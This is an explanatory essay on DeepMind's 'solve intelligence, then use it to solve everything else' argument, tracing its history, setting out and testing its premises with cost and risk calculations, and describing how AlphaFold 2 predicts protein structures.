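# The "solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else" argument for building general AI

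## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

"Solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else" is the founding slogan of DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. The argument is that the best way to solve hard problems, from disease to fundamental physics, is to build a general artificial intelligence first and then apply it to them.

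Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has been the argument's main advocate. He later said he had used it in 2010 to ask investors for money. In public talks from 2015 on, he used it to explain why a company that hoped to cure disease employed a hundred or more scientists to teach software to play video games. Hassabis (2016) gave one of the fullest early statements of the argument in a lecture at Oxford on 24 February 2016. He granted that the second step might sound fantastical but said that it follows naturally from the first, a claim that is the subject of most of the disagreement about the argument.

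### The terms

Most present-day AI systems learn how to do a task instead of following rules that engineers wrote out. Engineers write a program with a great many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers, over large quantities of examples or attempts, until the program does better. Its performance is measured by an objective function, a formula that turns any output into a score. For a game-playing program the score might be points won, while for a language model, which learns from text, the score at the start of training is how well it predicts the next fragment of a passage. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, picks an action that should bring it closer to a goal, observes what happened and picks again. General models such as Gemini, GPT and Claude were developed from language models, and people now often run them as agents.

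Some problems have a clean objective, which is a measurable target, set in advance, for judging any proposed answer. In a messy problem, someone must first work out the target, which data matter, or what the right question is.

A specialised system does one job. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known scientific example. Hassabis's example in 2016 was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers would have had to start from scratch to make it play noughts and crosses. Hassabis, a student at Cambridge during the match, was more impressed by Kasparov, who could compete with the machine and also speak several languages, drive a car and tie his shoelaces.

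General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), would have Kasparov's breadth. Hassabis defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and he repeated that definition to Kantrowitz in an early 2026 interview, *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*. The word "all" makes this a demanding standard, because a general model can write software and prove theorems and still fall short of it. In the same interview, Hassabis named continual learning as one missing capability and said nobody had yet worked out how to achieve it.

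### Good's last invention

The idea that one machine might take over the work of solving problems is much older than DeepMind. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, whose opening sentence ties human survival to the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine". He meant one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. In a passage reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make",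 provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good and Hassabis both conclude that the general machine should be built first because it would make everything after it easier. Good relied on machines improving machines, and his machine had to be far better than any human. Hassabis's early statements don't rely on runaway self-improvement, only on a system about as broad as a human mind that scientists can apply to one problem after another.

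### Legg's measure

"Solve intelligence" means little until somebody says what intelligence is, and Legg had worked on that before DeepMind existed. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the definitions that psychologists had offered and boiled them down to one line: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". (Marcus Hutter was Legg's doctoral supervisor.)

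To make this precise, they borrowed from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. An agent acts on an environment, which returns observations and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. They illustrate this with a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each right guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, a more capable agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The agent doesn't have to be told the aim of the game because it can learn it from the rewards.

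The measure itself adds up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) shrinks as environments get more complicated, so simple ones count most. A perfect chess program that can do nothing else does well in very few of the environments in the sum, so its total is low.

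Legg's definition makes intelligence a matter of breadth, so anyone who "solved" intelligence in his sense would, more or less by definition, have a machine able to tackle other problems. But each problem has to be posed as an environment that gives rewards. Legg and Hutter thought this condition was easy to meet, and wrote that seemingly any game, challenge, problem or test fits the framework "without too much effort". That is plainly true of coin-guessing, but for a question such as what causes Alzheimer's disease, somebody would have to decide what earns the reward, and deciding that may be a large part of the research.

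There is also no computer that can calculate the measure exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a usable test from it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which lists DeepMind as Legg's affiliation. Their reason was that without a more precise definition, people trying to build generally intelligent machines would have no reliable way to measure progress. Legg wanted a scale that could include humans, dogs and chatbots, while Hassabis uses the human mind as the standard to reach.

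### The summer of 2010

Legg finished his doctorate in 2008. USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) describes his thesis as a study of a theoretical model of optimal AI. He then moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where Hassabis was a research fellow. In August 2010 both men spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference on the prospect of machines smarter than people. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Legg's talk as "Universal measures of intelligence" and Hassabis's as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI".

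Two days before the talk, Hassabis explained the approach in an interview, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). He had built specialised AI for video games, then left in 2005 to take a doctorate in neuroscience because he thought it would be crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint. He wanted the brain's algorithms, the procedures it uses to get from an image to an idea such as "city" or "heavy", and he planned to run them in silicon in whatever form suited the hardware. He did not mean to copy the brain's wiring, and he reckoned that projects simulating neurons one by one were at least 50 years from AGI.

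All of this concerns step one. The evidence for step two in 2010 is recollection. Hassabis told the president of Stanford University, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published, that the business plan he took to British venture capitalists that year was "literally step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else", and that it left people confused. He added that solving intelligence had meant building AGI, and everything else had meant the big questions in science and medicine. A founder's memory after sixteen years is weak evidence for the exact words, but he is probably right about the substance. *DeepMind and Google*, Hal Hodson's magazine history of the company, likewise describes early hopes that AGI would deal with the causes of human misery. It puts the first funding at about £2m, including £1.4m from the investor Peter Thiel.

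### The wording, 2014 to 2016

Climateer Invest's *Google's Intelligence Designer* (December 2014), a partial reprint of an MIT Technology Review profile, expresses the idea without using the phrase. It describes software that could learn when faced with almost any problem, and quotes Hassabis as hoping that AI would speed up work on disease.

The earliest documented use of "solve everything else" appears to be in a talk that Hassabis gave in May 2015 at Zeitgeist, a Google event. IBTimes UK (2015) reported that DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else", and that he described the company as an Apollo Programme for AI, with over 100 research scientists. 33rd Square (2015) reported the same two steps from the talk and added that "AI Scientists" would carry out the second, a detail that later versions often omit. The Apollo comparison fits the first step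 better than the second, because NASA had a single target that anyone could check, putting a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely, while "everything else" is neither single nor easy to check.

In November 2015 Hassabis took the message to physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Science* (2015), said the talk would cover how AI could help other sciences. Clemency Burton-Hill described the mission to general readers in a profile for The Observer. *Demis Hassabis*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the profile to 16 February 2016. The Oxford lecture followed eight days later.

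DeepMind also had a more modest version. A recruitment profile on Escape the City, undated but later than the sale to Google, reads "Solve intelligence. Use it to make the world a better place." Business Insider attributes the same aim to the company. This second step is far easier to achieve, since one useful medical tool makes the world somewhat better and leaves nearly everything unsolved. But in 2018 The Times Magazine still gave the company's mission as solving intelligence and then using that to solve everything else.

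### Why a tool before a science

Hassabis says that he wanted above all to understand nature. Physics was his favourite subject at school, and he was drawn to questions like the nature of time and reality. He could have become a physicist, but he told the Stanford audience that there were too many big questions for one lifetime, so he decided to build tools that would help the best experts in every field move faster. He had earlier said in Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* that he thought building AI "would be the fastest route" to some of the answers. After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, he gave the same motive in the Nobel Prize's interview *Demis Hassabis* (2024) and called AI potentially the ultimate tool to help scientists.

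At Zeitgeist in 2015 he gave a more philosophical reason. He had compared physics with the study of the mind and decided the mind was more important, because people interpret the external world through it.

Hassabis gave the fullest version of the reasoning in the Oxford lecture. He named two obstacles to progress. One was the flood of data, in genomics and almost every other field. The other was the complexity of the systems people want to master, such as climate, disease, energy, macroeconomics and high-energy physics. He suggested that even an Einstein might need a lifetime to master such a system and have no time left to innovate. If the capacity of the human mind is what limits progress, building more mental capacity would help with all of these problems at once, while working directly on any one of them would leave the limit in place. He said his dream was "A.I. scientists or A.I. assisted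 science". A.I. scientists would do the research themselves, whereas A.I. assisted science would leave a human scientist in charge.

Hassabis said in both 2015 and 2016 that human-level AI was decades away. On that timeline, building it first is the fastest way to solve a problem only if the problem would otherwise take even longer, or if the work produces useful results along the way. He seems to have counted on the latter. In the same lecture he promised announcements within a year or so on health care, robotics and smart assistants, using extensions and components of what DeepMind had built for games. So even in 2016 the company did not intend to finish solving intelligence before starting on other problems.

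### Why games came first

DeepMind's founders thought that a thinking machine must learn from a rich stream of sensory data, as animals do. Many researchers who hold that view build robots, but DeepMind chose games. Hassabis gave several reasons at Oxford. Games supply unlimited training data, which mattered to a small company with little of its own, and researchers can run thousands of agents at once. Other people designed the games, so DeepMind's scientists could not unconsciously devise tests that suited their own algorithms. Most games also keep score, which lets a team see whether each small change has helped. He told the Stanford audience much the same in 2026, saying that games are self-contained and have clear objective functions.

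The first big test used Atari games from the 1970s and 1980s. The system received the raw screen, about 30,000 numbers per frame, and an instruction to maximise the score, but no information about which object it controlled or what earned points. Hassabis remembers it losing every game of Pong 21–0 for months while the company's money ran down. Then it won a point, and later it began to win games. By the time of the Oxford lecture, he could show it playing Space Invaders better than any human after about a day of practice.

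DeepMind required the same design, with the same settings, to handle every game. The learning method was general, but the researchers trained a fresh copy on each game, and a copy that had mastered Space Invaders had learned nothing about Pong. Hassabis still thought this approach could lead to human-level intelligence. He said reinforcement learning would be sufficient if researchers could make it work perfectly, and his evidence was that brains use it. Experiments on monkeys in the 1990s had found dopamine neurons carrying out a form of it. This inference is weaker than he made it sound, because the experiments show only that reinforcement learning is one of the things brains do. Brains may need much else too, and later in the lecture he himself listed memory and other advances among the requirements.

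In O'Reilly's *Demis Hassabis*, a chapter from a 2018 book of interviews, Hassabis says that "games are just our training domain" and that the aim was to develop algorithms for real-world problems. But DeepMind had picked games partly for their clear objectives, which climate, disease and macroeconomics mostly lack. Hassabis turned to science straight after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and he began with protein folding, which did have a clear objective.

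## What premises does the argument need?

The slogan gives the order of work but no reason for it. Hassabis supplied the reasons separately, over a decade of lectures and interviews. Put together, they make six premises and a conclusion:

1. It is possible to build general AI.
2. Its ability will carry over to fields that its makers did not build it for.
3. A shortage of intelligence is what holds hard problems back.
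4. Specialised systems cannot do the same work, or can do it only later or at greater cost.
5. Building general AI should come before applying it.
6. The gain outweighs the risk and the cost.

*Conclusion: the best way to solve hard problems in general is to build general AI first and then apply it to them.*

Premise 5 concerns only the order of work, so it does not restate the conclusion, though it may appear to. Someone could accept the first four premises and still want to use each unfinished system as it becomes available, which is roughly what DeepMind did. The conclusion also includes the claim that the plan is the *best* one, which depends on the comparison with specialised systems and the weighing of risk.

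### How the premises depend on one another

The definition of general AI affects both how hard it is to build and whether premise 2 is true. The psychologist Steven Pinker finds most descriptions of AGI either circular or mystical, with the mystical ones describing an all-knowing power to solve any problem. If AGI means such a power, premise 2 is true by definition, and all the doubt is about premise 1.

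A lower bar has the opposite effect. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, uses "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Such a system is much easier to build than a universal problem-solver. But the median human cannot cure Alzheimer's disease, so on this definition the argument needs something more than AGI, perhaps a huge number of copies working together or what the report calls artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

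Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, a definition that falls somewhere between the two. In July 2026 he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI in this sense is "probably only a few short years away". Someone who says both that AGI is near and that it will end disease may mean a different system in each claim.

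Premise 2 also faces a mathematical objection. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best on every problem. The paper adds that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less available for each task as the number of tasks grows. In practice, engineers also encounter negative transfer, where training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. The paper argues for using separate AI systems for tasks as different as protein folding and folding laundry.

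The theorem is weaker support than it looks, because it covers every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern. Scientists study one world, where the same physics applies everywhere. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. Experiments have to settle whether chemistry, genomics and climate science share enough structure for this to work, and the results so far differ from field to field.

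Hassabis had already argued about this in public with Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper and a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. In December 2025 Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said brains are "extremely general" and can learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That condition is also a problem for Hassabis's own argument. A system that can eventually learn any field satisfies premise 2, but premise 4 requires it to get there sooner or more cheaply than a specialist would.

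Premise 3 can fail even if the AI is highly intelligent, because a field may lack data, money, laboratories or people willing to share results. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) argues that social and institutional factors are often the main constraint on what AI does for science.

On premise 4, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) note in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* that the usual arguments against specialisation are about human labour, and argue that the same arguments favour specialisation in machines. This is plausible, since a worker who does one narrow thing all day may get bored, or be stranded when the job goes, and neither is a concern with a protein-folding program.

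The best reply for general AI is that a problem has to be defined before anyone can build a specialised system for it. Channing and Ghosh list what makes a scientific problem suit AI: plenty of systematic data, clear measures of success, well-understood uncertainty, repeatable experiments and simulations to draw on. Many messy problems lack most of these. A general AI might work out the target for itself, which a specialised system can't do. But Channing and Ghosh also found that the AI of 2025 was good at searching within a well-defined problem and poor at deciding which problem to pose. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, credits newer systems with highly autonomous research but still has a human scientist define the objective. So the reply depends on an ability that general AI would have by definition but that general models have yet to show reliably.

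### Necessity, efficiency and sufficiency

People who repeat the slogan may mean any of three claims, which need different premises. The necessity version is that some major problems will not be solved without general AI. The efficiency version is that general AI would solve many problems sooner or more cheaply than separate specialised systems. The sufficiency version is that once general AI exists, the other problems will be solved.

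| Version | Premises it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Premise 4 in its strong form ("cannot"), and premise 3 for the problems in question | Whether anyone can build general AI, and whether it would succeed |
| Efficiency | Premises 1, 2 and 3 for a good number of problems, and premise 4 in its weak form ("later or at greater cost") | Whether people would have solved the problems anyway |
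| Sufficiency | Premises 2 and 3 for every problem | Whether specialised systems would have done as well |

Neither the necessity version nor the sufficiency version is by itself a reason to build general AI. The necessity version could be true even if general AI were impossible and the problems stayed unsolved, and the sufficiency version could be true even if specialised systems would solve everything by the same date. The efficiency version comes closer, but it still needs premises 5 and 6 to support building general AI first.

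Sufficiency is the hardest premise to defend, because one problem that needs something other than intelligence is enough to refute it. A magazine profile of DeepMind, reprinted in the petroleum engineers' journal JPT, claims that human-level intelligence with the speed and scale of computers "will make problems that currently appear insoluble disappear". Genewein, DeepMind co-founder Legg and their colleagues reject a claim that strong. They write that even a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or return the climate to its pre-industrial state.

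### How a weak claim can support a strong conclusion

A speaker can move between these versions without anyone noticing. Hassabis's more careful statements are modest. In an interview for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he again described AI as potentially the ultimate tool. In Fortune (2024), he and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote of AI accelerating "the pace of progress itself", which is the efficiency version. Hardly anyone would dispute that AI speeds up some research. But McDowell reports that Hassabis also told his Stanford audience that when he pitched "solve everything else" in 2010, "we really meant it".

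Suppose a sceptic doubts that any machine will solve everything else. A proponent answers that AI is a powerful tool for scientists and points to AlphaFold. The sceptic has to agree, and the proponent concludes that the world should build general AI first. But the evidence is about a specialised system, while the conclusion is about a general one. The claim has also changed from "helps with some problems" to "is the best way to solve problems in general". Philosophers call this pattern a motte and bailey, after a type of castle whose defenders retreated to a tower when attacked and returned to the courtyard afterwards.

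None of this shows that Hassabis means to mislead. His defenders can fairly say that a slogan for investors is not a proof, and that a company can be right without solving everything. On that reading, he should be judged on the efficiency version, a claim about costs that can be checked with arithmetic.

### A break-even calculation

Say that general AI costs G to build, once, and that adapting it to each new problem costs a. A specialised system costs c per problem, with nothing to pay in advance. For n problems, the general route costs G + an and the specialised route costs cn. General AI is cheaper when G + an is less than cn, which means when

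n > G / (c − a)

Suppose G = 100, c = 2 and a = 0.5, in any unit of money or effort. Then G/(c − a) is about 66.7, so general AI requires less in total once there are at least 67 problems to solve. For 67 problems, the general route takes 133.5 units and the specialised route takes 134. For 20 problems, general AI would be a poor investment, since it would take 110 units instead of 40. For 200 problems, it would halve the total from 400 to 200.

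The same trade between breadth and fit appears in theoretical form in Genewein and colleagues' discussion of AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg's measure of intelligence. They note that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the set grows broader. This guarantee doesn't establish how broad the set has to be, though, and no computer can run AIXI.

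The result depends heavily on transfer, meaning how well ability in one field carries over to another. If adapting the general system costs 1.5 per problem instead of 0.5, the break-even point rises from 67 problems to just over 200. If adapting it costs as much as building a specialised system, the general system never breaks even.

Transfer can also fail outright. Suppose the general system works on only a share t of the problems, and scientists find out which ones only after paying to adapt it to each. They must then build a specialised system for every failure as well, so the threshold becomes G/(tc − a). In the example, if t is one half, the break-even point is again just past 200 problems. If t is one quarter, the expected saving on each problem is zero, so the general system never breaks even.

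Premise 3 matters here too, because the choice between general and specialised AI makes much less difference when intelligence is a small part of what solving a problem takes. Suppose each problem also needs 10 units of data-gathering and laboratory work, whichever kind of AI the scientists use. The break-even point is still 67 problems, because both routes need the same extra work. But for 200 problems, the general route now takes 2,200 units and the specialised route 2,400, so the saving falls from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent.

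Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. This makes specialised systems cheaper too, so it doesn't necessarily favour the general route. If a and c both halved while G stayed the same, the break-even point would double to 134.

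A defender's best reply is that scientists don't have to pay G. Companies sell general models to programmers and office workers, who cover much of the cost of building them. A laboratory that can rent a finished model only has to check whether a is smaller than c. This is a good reason to use existing general models, but a weaker reason to build the next one, because somebody must still decide whether to spend the next G.

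The same formula works with time in place of money, but the order of work then matters more. Specialised systems can deliver results one by one from the start, whereas a strict two-step plan delivers nothing until G has passed. If general AI was decades away, as Hassabis estimated in 2015, a specialised project that took five years would have served a patient with a treatable disease better.

No version of this calculation supports the claim that general AI is necessary. The formula gives every problem a finite specialised cost c, so it assumes that specialised systems could solve all of them. The necessity claim requires c to be infinite for some problems, and its proponents would have to show this separately for each one.

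### From "it would help" to "build it now"

The argument also needs the premise that building general AI now is better than building it later or spending the money on something else. Even if general AI would help a great deal with hard problems, it wouldn't follow that anyone should build it now. A new drug, for example, may help patients and still need five more years of trials.

Hassabis treats the benefits of AGI and the timing of its development as separate matters. He has written that AGI would be among the most beneficial technologies ever invented, but only "if built and deployed responsibly". Semafor reported that in July 2026 he proposed a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and a coordinated slowdown among the leading laboratories if major risks emerged. These views are consistent because expecting a benefit doesn't commit him to a date.

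As a rough calculation, suppose that delaying general AI by a year loses a year of benefits, B, but lowers the chance of a catastrophe by p. If the catastrophe would destroy benefits worth L, the delay is worthwhile when pL is greater than B. If L is as large as a thousand years of benefits, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than a tenth of a percentage point. These figures are invented, but they show that even someone who expects enormous benefits can have reason to wait, because a catastrophe would destroy more if the benefits would have been larger and longer-lasting.

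The strongest case for hurrying is that this calculation treats everyone's losses as interchangeable, when someone who will die next year of a disease that general AI could cure gains nothing from a safer machine in ten years. Defenders can also say that if one careful company holds back, a less careful one will go ahead, so the delay won't have improved safety. That may justify a particular company in joining the race, but it doesn't show that the race is good for the world, and it equally supports the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis suggested. There is a separate dispute about how large the risks are and whether specialised systems would avoid them.

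### People with tools are already general

No specialised system works alone, so premise 4 should compare general AI with a specialised system and the person using it. A biologist picks the question, runs AlphaFold, notices when the answer looks odd and decides what to try next. Because the biologist has general intelligence, the two together can take on any problem a biologist can think of, with more than human skill at some of the steps. Similarly, Kasparov using Deep Blue would have had both his own breadth and the machine's skill at chess.

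It is harder for Hassabis to reject this point because he argued, in reply to LeCun, that brains can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. If so, computers and specialised software extend an already general intelligence by providing memory and saving time, and it is hard to name a problem that only a general machine could ever solve.

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg (2026) show how such combinations can win. They model an economy of coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who score the reverse. Each job needs both skills, and the model combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, an average that a low score pulls down sharply. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, which gives it a competence of 5. A machine that scores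 3 at both would outperform any of these people individually but not the team. Imas and colleagues call this effect "mosaic intelligence".

Others expect machines to become general in the same way. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents with complementary skills that together can do jobs none of them could do alone, such as producing a financial analysis. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents rather than a single mind. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) also includes people, and counts professionals who work alongside AI as part of an intelligence explosion already under way. If any of this is right, building good specialists and connecting them might be a way to carry out step one, and the choice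 in premise 4 is less stark than it seems.

The point about people and tools has a limit, which Genewein and colleagues identify when defining superintelligence. People can do more as their technology improves, and at the extreme they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. Genewein and colleagues exclude this case as against the spirit of their definition, but it is almost exactly DeepMind's plan. The objection to premise 4 therefore has force only if the tools are specialised.

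Defenders of general AI can accept all this and reply that their case doesn't rest on breadth alone. Somebody has to direct the specialised tools, and trained people are scarce. Hassabis pointed to the same limit in his remark about Einstein at Oxford. In Imas and colleagues' model, human expertise is in fixed supply, while anyone who pays for the computing can copy an AI's expertise. Human teams also stop gaining from size quite early. In the model, twelve specialists produce more as two firms of six than as one firm of twelve, because people lose information when they hand work to one another. Copies of an AI could pass on everything they know, and if they coordinated well enough, each copy's output would keep rising as the group grew.

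This is the best answer available, and it supports the efficiency version, because general AI would be doing more of what people with tools can already do. It also depends on AI agents coordinating well, and Imas and colleagues describe current agents as fairly poor at this. They cite Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who credits teamwork among agents with less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs and gives most of the credit to single agents that can work on one problem for a long time.

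## What does AlphaFold show about the need for generality?

Sceptics can cite AlphaFold as a specialised system that solved a famous scientific problem without general AI. Defenders can answer that it came from a laboratory trying to build general AI. Judging between them requires some knowledge of the problem and of how much of the solution was specific to proteins.

### The protein-structure problem

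A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins were known, out of billions of known sequences.

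In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein's amino acid sequence encodes its shape. He later proposed that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, so predicting the shape would mean searching for that minimum. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) note in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* that a chain of 100 amino acids trying shapes at random would need about 10^52 years to find the right one, yet most simple proteins fold within seconds. Simulating the physics atom by atom had worked only for chains of up to about 80 amino acids.

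In the early 1990s several groups reported success at predicting protein structures, but some of their predictions were for proteins whose structures they already knew. So in 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and his colleagues started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a blind test that runs every two years. The organisers choose proteins with unpublished structures, teams send in predictions, and assessors score the predictions without knowing which team made them.

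The main score, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. To calculate it, assessors lay the prediction over the true structure, calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within each of four distances of their true positions (1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms), and average the four percentages (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*). A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Percentages of 50, 70, 90 and 100 would give a score of 77.5. A score of 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall layout is right, and above 95 a prediction is as accurate as an experimental model.

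Progress in predicting protein structures largely stopped between 2002 and 2016. The idea that restarted it came from academic biology. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so correlated mutations across related proteins are clues to which amino acids touch. From around 2010, better statistical methods made these clues reliable, and academic groups soon applied deep learning to them. DeepMind first entered CASP, the field's prediction contest, in 2018. Its original AlphaFold ranked first, but it had the best model for only about a third of the targets.

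### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, a complete redesign, starts by using standard programs to search databases for proteins related to a given sequence. One of the databases covers about 2.2 billion sequences. The programs line up the related proteins in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain. The system can also use the known structures of a few related proteins as templates. It keeps a second table, with an entry for every pair of amino acids, where it builds up information about their relative positions.

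A stack of 48 network blocks called the Evoformer refines the two tables together. It uses attention, a mechanism that lets a network learn which parts of its input should influence which others. In every block, patterns in the alignment update the pair table, and the pair table affects how the columns of the alignment exchange information. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the designers made the Evoformer update each pair of amino acids using the other two sides of the triangles that the pair belongs to.

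The structure module then turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and repeatedly adjusts each one's position and rotation. At this stage it doesn't force neighbouring pieces to stay joined, because an unbreakable chain would be much harder to rearrange. The module also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

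Training needs a measure of error. The main one is called frame-aligned point error (FAPE). Take one amino acid, line up the predicted and true structures so that it has the same position and orientation in both, and measure how far each atom is from where it should be. Then do the same for every other amino acid and take the average:

FAPE = average over all k and i of min(d(k, i), c)

Here d(k, i) is the distance between the predicted and true positions of atom i when the structures are lined up on amino acid k, and c limits how much any one misplaced atom can count. FAPE can tell a protein from its mirror image, which a score that used only the distances between atoms could not do, because those distances are the same in both.

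After one pass, the network feeds its output back in as input and runs again, up to three more times. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling. They read out a structure after every block of every pass, 192 structures in all. For one protein, the final shape appeared within the first few blocks, but for a difficult coronavirus protein, the network kept rearranging the pieces almost to the end.

The team trained the system on structures released by the end of April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures. Far more protein sequences are known than structures, so the team also used self-distillation. A first network predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences, and the team kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of its examples from these predictions and the rest from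 the PDB. They also hid parts of the alignments and trained the network to fill them in, a technique borrowed from language models. A full training run took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's specialised AI chips.

### The blind test

AlphaFold 2 was one of 146 entries in the 2020 round, CASP14. Its median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. Both figures come from Jumper and colleagues, whose measure drops the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each protein. On the ordinary measure, Bouatta and colleagues put AlphaFold 2's error below 1.6 Å for half of the cases. Its median GDT-TS was 92.4 overall and 87 for the hardest targets, which had no detectable relatives of known structure. Two years earlier, the first AlphaFold had scored 68.5 overall and 58.9 on the hardest targets. Only about five of AlphaFold 2's predictions scored below 70, and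 three of those were for parts of larger complexes.

The scores were so high that one assessor, as Lupas and colleagues recall, said the anonymous group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, therefore entered a membrane receptor from their own laboratory, whose structure they had failed to work out for almost a decade. The answer could not have been leaked because nobody knew it. They solved the structure readily with AlphaFold 2's prediction.

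Jumper and colleagues also tested the system on more than 3,000 newer protein chains that had no close match in the training data. The median error was 1.46 Å, so the result didn't depend on CASP's choice of targets.

### How much knowledge of proteins did it need?

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component of a system, retrain it and see how much worse it gets. The ablations of AlphaFold 2 showed that its accuracy came from many components rather than a single trick.

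AlphaFold2's structure module has an elaborate form of attention that takes account of three-dimensional geometry. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi (2021) points out in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that removing this attention made almost no difference to accuracy so long as recycling stayed in. Accuracy fell considerably only when both were removed. Many researchers had expected the attention to be essential, and the result shocked AlQuraishi, who had worked on the same problem and reviewed the AlphaFold2 paper for the journal.

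Explicit physics mattered even less. AlphaFold 2 forms hydrogen bonds correctly although nobody gave it a formula for scoring them. A final clean-up with a standard physics program removes impossible bond angles and overlapping atoms but doesn't make the prediction more accurate.

AlphaFold depends heavily on evolutionary data. Its accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences. The team also reran the CASP14 proteins without two large databases, which include sequences from organisms that biologists have never grown in a laboratory. Leaving out either one lowered average accuracy by less than one GDT point, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1 points, and a few proteins lost more than 20.

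The designers put most of their knowledge of proteins into the layout of the network and the choice of data. AlQuraishi sees the triangle updates as the best example, because they make it easy for related distances to influence each other without imposing a rule. The network still has plenty to learn, but it is designed for proteins. Removing parts one or two at a time also does not test how well a general-purpose network would have done without any of this design.

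### Hassabis's three criteria

Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, gave three criteria for a problem that suits AI:

1. a massive space of possible combinations to search;
2. a clear objective function to optimise against;
3. a lot of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

He repeated them to Manyika in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026) and described them as a guide to what "the AI techniques we have today" can tackle.

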